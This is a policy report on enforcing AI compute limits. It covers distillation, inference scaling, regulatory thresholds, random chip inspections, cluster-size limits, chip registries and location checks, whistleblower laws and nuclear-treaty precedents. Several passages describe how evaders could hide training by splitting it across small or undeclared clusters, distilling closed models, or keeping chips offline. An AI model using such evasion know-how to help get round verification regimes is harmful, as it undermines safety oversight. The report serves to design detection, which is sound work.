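Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of a stronger one, the teacher. Strictly, the student learns from the probabilities the teacher assigns to every possible next token, but people now use the word for training on the teacher's text alone.

DeepSeek distilled R1 into several smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family. According to Epoch AI, this took about 800,000 examples of roughly 5,000 tokens each, or 4 billion tokens in all. The table shows the results on AIME and MATH, two sets of competition mathematics problems, and on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. The last column estimates the compute for a single pass through the data, at six FLOP per parameter per token.

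| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA | One pass on one H100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% | – |
| Student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% | 22 days |
| Student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% | 10 days |
| Student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% | 5 days |
| Student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% | 1 day |

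One training pass for the largest student takes about 7.7 × 10^20 FLOP. Sixteen H100s could finish one pass in a day and a half, and three in just over four days. The same cluster could run R1 to write the 4 billion tokens in about two and a half days, or longer if many of the answers were wrong and had to be thrown away. These times exclude the students' original pre-training, which Alibaba had already done.

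How much compute distillation saves depends on the test. Epoch AI compares distilled models with what extra pre-training would have achieved. On GPQA, distillation improved scores as much as using several times the pre-training compute would have, and on MATH as much as using at least a hundred times the compute. Broader evidence points to smaller savings. The open model Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks with a sixth of the training tokens, but distillation was only part of its recipe. When people compared answers from GPT-5 and the smaller GPT-5 mini, they preferred GPT-5 only about 56% of the time, though the mini model does much worse on some other tests.

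Epoch AI concludes that distillation can probably cut the compute needed for broad, near-frontier ability severalfold, but not tenfold. It expects a much larger reduction for a narrow skill. This weakens premise 1 more if the rule targets a single dangerous skill than if it targets general ability.

An evader can also distil a closed model by paying to use it and training on its outputs, which partly avoids the lag between open-weight and closed models. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling its Claude models. MiniMax allegedly had at least 10 million exchanges with Claude, which would make 100 billion tokens at 10,000 tokens each. Training a model with 37 billion active parameters on that much text would take about 2.2 × 10^22 FLOP, or six weeks on 16 H100s.

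However, student models lose ability as they get smaller, and Epoch AI would be surprised if a student one-hundredth the size of its teacher kept the same broad set of skills. Students may do well on popular benchmarks but worse elsewhere, especially on tasks that require a lot of factual knowledge. Reasoning across many kinds of tasks also usually requires large-scale reinforcement learning. And the owner of a closed model can keep the strongest version to itself or selected customers, so that others can't distil it.

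### More computation for each answer

A small cluster can also improve a model's results without changing the model. Reasoning models do better when they work on a problem for longer, and a user can have a model make many attempts and keep the best. At the speed assumed above, 16 H100s could generate about 50 billion tokens on a single problem in a month. The extra tokens help most when the user can easily recognise a correct answer, for example by testing whether a program works.

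It is unclear how far inference can replace training. Barnett points out that if dangerous performance takes a great deal of inference, only large clusters could supply it, and those would already be monitored under an agreement. But some worrying results are already cheap. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the updates, at roughly $1,000 each. If an H100 rents for $2.50 an hour, $1,000 pays for 16 of them for about a day.

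### How rules count further training

The MIRI draft sets a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP for post-training because many powerful models already exist. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models above 10^24 FLOP as of mid-2025. Many of these have public weights, so governments can't realistically stop people from using them. Governments can still try to prevent large modifications.

The limit would forbid a repeat of R1's post-training, if the estimate of 3 × 10^23 FLOP is roughly right. It would allow a developer to distill R1 into the largest student, since that took less than a hundredth of the compute the limit allows. One pass of that training is also below 10^22 FLOP, so the developer would not need approval. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a much better way of using fine-tuning or inference would seriously endanger the agreement, perhaps with little warning.

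Under the European Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies another company's general-purpose model becomes the provider of a new one only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For Kimi K2.5, a third is about 1.9 × 10^24 FLOP, which would take 16 H100s almost ten years. The Commission's *General FAQ* says that modifiers will exceed this threshold only in exceptional circumstances.

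Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27* explains that if the modifier doesn't know the original model's training compute and can't estimate it, the threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP for models with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 FLOP for others. A modifier who crosses the threshold usually has duties only for the modification. But artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* says that anyone who crosses it with a systemic-risk model must meet all the duties for such models, including notifying the Commission. The original developer can't use the one-third rule to treat an upgrade as a separate model because, as Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) notes, all its later training belongs to the same model.

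The one-third rule spares thousands of small companies that adapt models for ordinary uses. But it is a poor measure of danger, since a little further training can add a lot of ability. The EU's count of total training compute has a similar weakness when a model is distilled. The count includes generating synthetic data and training the student on it, but the activities it names do not include training the teacher. A student could therefore gain much of the ability of a teacher trained with more than 10^25 FLOP while its own count stays far below that figure.

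American state legislation offers even less protection against small modifications. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have treated a fine-tuned version of a covered model as a distinct model only if the fine-tuning used more than 3 × 10^25 FLOP. The threshold in SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act is about 130,000 times the compute of one pass in the R1 distillation.

### Once a dangerous model exists

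All these routes require a starting model that is already close to the capability in question. As long as no such model exists, or its developer secures the weights and restricts access, a cluster of 16 H100s can do little to create one. A limit on large training runs then also reduces the risk from small clusters.

That protection ends if a dangerous model gets out. Barnett argues that governments would then have to control the hardware that can run it, which is much harder than controlling training. They could not rely on deletion either, because training leaves many copies and intermediate versions on different machines, and nobody has a reliable way to prove that all of them are gone. Governments might stop the weights from spreading further if only a few organisations had them, but not after thousands of people had downloaded them.

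The relevant number of chips would then fall from the tens of thousands used to train the model to the dozen or so needed to run it. Two servers would be enough, whether they were smuggled or bought legally by an owner who never had to declare them. For some models, one chip could be enough, because Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched frontier performance within a year or less.

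A small cluster would still make little difference to a race between countries, since running a model at scale takes many chips. But if the rule is meant to keep everyone from getting a capability, the threshold on new training no longer separates harmless clusters from dangerous ones. If developers keep releasing model weights, and open models stay about as far behind closed ones as they have been recently, a capability that first appears in a closed model could reach anyone with 16 H100s within four months to a year.

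## What rules and inspections can do about small leaks

If 16 chips are enough to run a dangerous model, an authority has to decide how small a cluster to look for and how much to spend on the search. Koopmanschap and Barten split enforcement into three jobs: preventing misuse of monitored chips, bringing new chips under monitoring, and finding existing undeclared chips. They expect monitoring and tracking to keep working as the limit on cluster size falls, though at a rising cost. Finding undeclared chips gets much harder, because a site with fewer than about 10,000 H100-equivalents soon looks like any other commercial building.

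### Random inspections of declared chips

Inspectors don't need to examine every declared chip. Suppose that a fraction q of an owner's chips took part in a forbidden run, and that any one of them would reveal the run to an inspector. A randomly chosen chip misses the run with probability 1 − q, and n independent choices all miss it with probability (1 − q)^n. To find the run with probability p, inspectors therefore need

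n = ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − q)

The table applies this to an owner with 100,000 chips.

| Chips in the forbidden run | Share of the owner's chips | Inspections for a 90% chance | Inspections for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10% | 22 | 44 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 230 | 460 |
| 100 | 0.1% | 2,300 | 4,600 |
| 10 | 0.01% | 23,000 | 46,000 |

Finding a run that uses a tenth as many chips takes about ten times as many inspections. Raising the chance of finding a run from 90% to 99% only doubles the number of inspections. Inspectors who never check the same chip twice would need slightly fewer, about 20,600 instead of 23,000 for the ten-chip run.

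In reality a chip keeps no record of its past work unless someone designs it to. Shavit proposes that each chip save a snapshot of the part of the model in its memory at random moments, and store a short digital fingerprint of it. The owner would later have to produce training records that match the fingerprint. His formula for the number of chips to inspect in each monitoring period is

s = ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − q × (1 − e^(−f × m))) × m / T

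where m is the length of the period in days, f is the average number of snapshots per chip per day, and T is the length of the run in days. The term 1 − e^(−f × m) is the chance that a chip in the run saved at least one snapshot during the period. With one snapshot every ten days on average and a 30-day period, it is 95%. The factor m / T reflects the extra chances that inspectors get to catch a longer run.

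For small q, the formula gives a 90% chance of detection with about 2.4 inspections a year for each forbidden run that the whole stock of chips could complete in that year. At full speed, 100,000 H100s could complete about 10,000 runs of GPT-3's size annually, so a 90% chance of catching one would take about 24,000 inspections a year. The same chips could complete only 25 runs of 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP a year, so 60 inspections would be enough.

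Shavit also estimated how many inspectors it would take to monitor the whole world. He assumed 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, and a limit of about 10^25 FLOP. That would require 232,000 chip inspections a year, or 232 inspectors if each could check 1,000 chips a year. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities, had 280 inspectors in 2021. The next table extends his calculation to other limits.

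| Limit (FLOP) | Inspections per year | Inspectors |
|---|---|---|
| 10^27 | 2,300 | 2 or 3 |
| 10^26 | 23,000 | 23 |
| 10^25 | 230,000 | 230 |
| 10^24 | 2.3 million | 2,300 |

At 10^22 FLOP, where the MIRI draft begins to require approval, inspectors would have to check most of the world's chips every month.

These estimates treat all the chips as one stock, because several companies could each lend a few to a shared run. They also assume that every chip has the logging software, but older chips lack it. The estimates apply only to chips that the inspectors know about. If a run uses only undeclared chips, q is zero and no number of inspections will find it.

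### Why the MIRI draft sets its limit at 16 chips

The MIRI draft tries to keep undeclared chips harmless by allowing only very small groups of them. Scher and colleagues chose a cutoff of 16 H100-equivalents partly to fit their limits on training. A cluster of that size could quickly pass the approval threshold of 10^22 FLOP but would take years to reach the ban at 10^24. With 8-bit numbers and 50% utilisation, 16 H100s would reach the approval threshold in 7.3 days and the ban in two years. With 16-bit numbers and 40% utilisation, they would take five years to reach the ban.

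A lower limit would be safer but harder to enforce. Scher and colleagues think a data centre with 100,000 chips is easy to find and one with 10,000 is probably fairly easy too. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. They therefore admit that even a limit of 16 chips will be hard to enforce, but say it may have to fall to 8.

MIRI's draft originally defined a cluster by computing speed alone. *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (MIRI, 2026) explains that an evader could have placed thousands of chips in small groups, each under the limit, and trained one model across them. The draft already forbade such training, but the owner of any one group could have denied taking part. In April 2026 MIRI added a limit of 1,280 gigabytes of accelerator memory, the amount in 16 H100s.

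Memory matters because each group normally has to hold a whole copy of the model. Older chips can have a lot of memory for their speed. The larger version of Nvidia's A100 has as much memory as an H100 but about a third of the speed, so the original definition would have allowed about 50 of them in one place, with 4,000 gigabytes of memory in total. The new definition allows 16. According to MIRI's simulations, the change nearly doubles the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model and requires five times as many sites. These results extrapolate from published experiments to runs much larger than anyone has tried.

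The memory limit gives less protection against runs just above the draft's own ban. Five groups of 16 H100s could together reach 10^24 FLOP in a year. They would legally count as one cluster, but an inspector who found one group would see only a server room of a permitted size.

Other proposals set their limits far higher. Aguirre's ban on clusters begins at about 6,300 times the capacity of 16 H100s, and Miotti and colleagues' at about 630 times. Both proposals would also require licences for much smaller clusters, but their bans on training don't start until 10^27 FLOP. At 40% utilisation, the largest cluster that needs no licence would take about 80 years to reach that amount under Aguirre's proposal and about 800 years under Miotti and colleagues'. Under the MIRI draft, that margin is only two to five years, even though its limit on clusters is by far the lowest.

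### Keeping track of chips after the sale

Inspectors need a reliable list of chips to sample from and ways to find chips that are missing from it. The table compares four measures that could help.

| Measure | What it needs | Status in late 2026 | Evasion it can reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | Unique identifiers, sales records, regular declarations | No international registry | Any number of new chips; fewer of those already sold |
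| Location checks | A secret key on each chip, servers nearby, a connection | Partly available; US bill pending | Any number of chips, if they are online |
| Whistleblower rewards | Money, legal protection, a safe way to report | US bill passed by the Senate | Any size, if enough people know |
| Challenge inspections | A right of entry and a reason to suspect a site | Used in arms control, but no AI treaty exists | Any size, once there is a lead |

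Ansari thinks a chip registry needs engineering work but no fundamental research. Fewer than two dozen factories could make advanced chips in 2023, so manufacturers could record each new chip at the factory. The MIRI draft gives countries 120 days to register their covered clusters. After that, they must update the list at least every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before any transfer. Under the draft, broken chips count as working until inspectors certify their destruction, because an owner could otherwise report good chips as scrap and keep them.

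Chips that manufacturers have already sold are the main gap. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect further work to identify many of the remaining owners but to leave around a million chips unaccounted for. Inspectors also won't always know where a chip is, even when they know who owns it.

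Random checks can also show whether a registry is still accurate, because Shavit's inspectors would compare chips' serial numbers with the owner's declaration. If 1% of registered chips were missing, checking 230 at random would have a 90% chance of finding at least one missing chip. That would give inspectors a reason to ask where the chip went, though it wouldn't prove that a forbidden training run had taken place.

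Location checks could cover the time between inspections. A trusted server sends a chip a challenge that only that chip can answer, using a secret key it holds, and times the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometres of the server. A chip in Shanghai would need at least about 25 milliseconds to answer a server in Singapore, however good its connection. The owner can make the chip seem further away by delaying its reply, but can't make it seem nearer without moving the key to another device.

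Ansari cites an estimate that such a system would need several dozen servers and cost less than $1 million to set up and run over several years. Nvidia's H100 already has security features that could support it. But a smuggler can keep a training cluster offline, and the authority would then learn only that some chips had stopped responding. Knowing where a chip is also reveals little about how it is used. A Chinese company that trains a model on rented chips in Malaysia would pass a check designed to keep the chips out of China.

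### The Chip Security Act

The US Congress may soon make some form of tracking compulsory through the Chip Security Act, which lawmakers introduced in May 2025 and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026. The bill would also require manufacturers to report credible information about diversion, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. In November, The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported that the Senate had included the act in its version of the annual defence bill, but the Trump administration had not endorsed it.

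A US bill would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad. Senator Tim Scott gave the last approval needed to include it in the final defence package on 3 December 2026, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress had not yet passed the package at that point, but it has passed one every year for half a century.

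How well this works will depend on which methods the department accepts. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026), which relays reporting by MIT Technology Review, says the bill allows inspections of facilities, sworn statements by companies, or signals from the chips. Signals are the hardest to evade, and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology also found them the cheapest. A sworn statement would add little protection against someone like Sun, who admitted his part in the Supermicro scheme and allegedly helped stage dummy servers for an American official.

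The industry association that Nvidia belongs to called the requirements untested and potentially unworkable. Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately, but never in writing, that they could comply. Nvidia did not confirm his account. Eastland reports that the company said in the week of the Senate hearing that it would require foreign neoclouds, firms that specialise in renting out AI chips, to install software that can report where their chips are.

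The bill would reveal a diverted chip but not disable it. Foster plans a stricter proposal for 2027 that would require advanced processors to verify a licence before working. Ansari warns that many countries would reject such a system if one government controlled it.

### Whistleblowers and challenge inspections

An employee can reveal a cluster that is too small for a satellite to notice. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which the Senate passed in May 2026 and sent to the House of Representatives, would pay for such information. According to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*, people whose original information leads to successful enforcement could receive 10% to 30% of the fines collected. BIS, the US export control agency, would have to open a secure reporting platform within 120 days of the bill becoming law and investigate credible reports within 60 days. The bill would bar employers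 from firing or harassing people who report lawfully.

These rewards could be attractive even in small cases. Fifty H100s cost about $1.6 million at 2025 prices. If BIS collected a fine equal to their value, the informant would receive between $160,000 and $470,000. But the bill covers violations of American export law, so it wouldn't reward someone for reporting an undeclared cluster of legally purchased chips.

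The chance of a report depends on how many people know the secret. If each person has an independent 2% chance of reporting it in a year, an operation with 100 participants has an 87% chance of being reported that year, compared with 10% for an operation with five. MIRI expects a frontier-scale network of small sites to need tens of thousands of locations, each visited by technicians, and doubts that all the technicians would stay silent. A single room with 32 chips may need only two or three people, who may be close colleagues.

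Inspectors can act on a tip through a challenge inspection, in which they demand access to a site that its owner has not declared. Ansari considers physical inspection ready to use because it needs no new technology, but it takes a lot of staff and shows only what is there on the day of the visit. The MIRI draft takes the idea of challenge inspections from the Chemical Weapons Convention and requires the Executive Council, initially the United States and China, to approve each one. The council acts by consensus, so either country could obstruct a search on its own territory.

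Without leads, challenge inspections would hardly ever find a small cluster. A site with 100 H100-equivalents draws about 100 kilowatts, and Koopmanschap and Barten note that millions of ordinary commercial customers draw a similar amount of power. If five hidden sites were scattered among a million such buildings, inspectors would have to visit about 370,000 at random for a 90% chance of finding at least one.

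### Combining several checks

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, propose combining six largely independent layers of verification. Three use technology: security features built into chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure quantities such as power use. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Each layer, if fully developed, should be able to verify compliance by itself, and the others would serve as backups if it failed.

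If six independent layers of detection each had only a 30% chance of catching a violation, there would be an 88% chance that at least one succeeded. But if a cluster is so small that only two layers have any chance of detecting it, the combined chance falls to 51%. The layers may also fail together. For example, a government that runs the secret project itself could threaten potential whistleblowers and coach the staff whom inspectors interview.

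Baker and colleagues say the personnel-based layers could begin with little preparation but would have uncertain results. The technical layers need substantial research before states could rely on them against a determined cheat. One simple tool, a cap on traffic between machines, is already at the prototype stage. In *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026) set the cap between two machines at a level that let them run models but made training impractically slow, even with a low-communication method. Their test used only four chips, and an inspector could impose the cap only on a cluster that somebody had declared or found.

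Baker and colleagues designed the six-layer plan for projects that use thousands of chips for several months, partly to avoid intruding on smaller users. Their confidence that states could eventually verify compliance therefore doesn't extend to a cluster of 16 or even 500 chips.

### The case for leaving small users alone

Lowering the cluster limit extends the rules to more people who have done nothing wrong. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. Lowering the limit from roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents to 100 could therefore multiply the number of sites inspectors must consider by 8 to 90. Many of these sites contain no AI chips, but inspectors would have to confirm that.

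Universities and small companies would bear much of the burden. Under the MIRI draft, an owner of 24 H100s might have to move them to a monitored data centre and use them remotely. Scher and colleagues don't consider this very onerous, since many people already rent computing power that way. But a research group that wanted to train a model with more than 10^22 FLOP would also have to show inspectors its code and data, which might include medical records or trade secrets. The draft tries to limit the harm through supervised access and possible exemptions for work such as medical technology. Shavit, by contrast, wanted to exempt some chips used for teaching and small-scale research from logging.

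Baker and colleagues warn that verification without proper restraint could expose confidential data, hinder innovation and concentrate power. They recommend privacy-preserving technology and, for monitoring systems that can also shut chips down, approval from several parties. Scher and colleagues concede that their proposed agreement carries some risk of authoritarian abuse, though they think the present course carries more.

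False alarms make the burden worse. If five of 10,000 small clusters were training forbidden models, a test that is right 95% of the time would flag about 500 innocent owners along with the five guilty ones. About 99% of the investigations would then be of people who had obeyed the rules. Ansari found no published false-positive rates for detecting training from power use, which an authority would need before relying on such a test.

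Investigators also have limited time, and the two largest alleged smuggling cases account for most of the diverted computing power. An officer who spends a month tracing 50 missing chips can't spend that month investigating a company that has imported 100,000. If export controls are meant to preserve a lead, pursuing the large cases first makes sense.

Investigators should still record small orders, because many of them can add up to a large one, as in the Aperia case. Comparing customers, addresses and payments across orders costs much less than searching every buyer's premises, and can show which small orders are worth a visit.

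### How many violations an authority can miss

The right level of enforcement also depends on what happens when it fails. Suppose ten developers try to break a rule, and the authority has a 90% chance of catching each one. Under a reporting rule, it would miss about one report in ten and still get most of the information it wanted. Under a ban, its chance of stopping all ten would be only 0.9^10, or about 35%. To raise that to 90%, it would need about a 99% chance of catching each developer.

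For declared chips, a 99% chance of detection takes only twice as many inspections as a 90% chance. Shavit's figures are for detecting a run within 30 days of its end. One way to catch violators earlier is to check for runs that have reached a fraction of the legal limit, but this takes many more inspectors. With a tenth of the limit and a 99% chance of detection, a worldwide ban at 10^25 FLOP would need about 4,600 inspectors instead of 230. That might be affordable for a treaty meant to prevent a catastrophe, but it would be wildly out of proportion for a law that only requires companies to publish a report.

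A reporting law can also rely more on penalties. New York's maximum fine for a first violation is only about 1% of the estimated cost of a run at its threshold. A larger fine might do more to deter a company willing to ignore the law than a higher chance of being caught. Fines are less useful against a government or a group that expects to gain enormous power from a forbidden model.

### Nuclear precedents

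Negotiators have often set the limits in nuclear treaties with detection in mind. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 left out underground explosions because they were hard to detect. A 1974 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union banned only those underground tests above 150 kilotons. Scher and colleagues cite both as precedents, the first for limiting a rule to what the parties can verify and the second for using a numerical threshold.

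A compute treaty could follow the 1963 example by regulating only clusters large enough for inspectors to find reliably, then adding smaller ones as detection improves. Scher and colleagues consider starting with data centres above 100,000 H100-equivalents and moving to those above 10,000 a month later. They warn that this schedule would give governments more time to hide chips.

Nuclear inspectors have a similar problem to chip inspectors, since countries can use the same centrifuges to enrich uranium for reactors and for bombs. The IAEA monitors more than 700 declared facilities, and Ansari compares a chip registry to the agency's accounting for nuclear material. He also argues that AI hardware doesn't need to be tamper-proof, as long as inspectors can detect tampering.

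The Non-Proliferation Treaty has worked even though it did not stop every country that wanted a bomb. India, Pakistan and Israel acquired nuclear weapons without signing it, and North Korea did so after leaving. Shavit still credits the system with helping to limit nuclear weapons to nine countries. Scher and colleagues set a stricter standard for superintelligence, under which the treaty would have failed as soon as the first of those four countries acquired a weapon.
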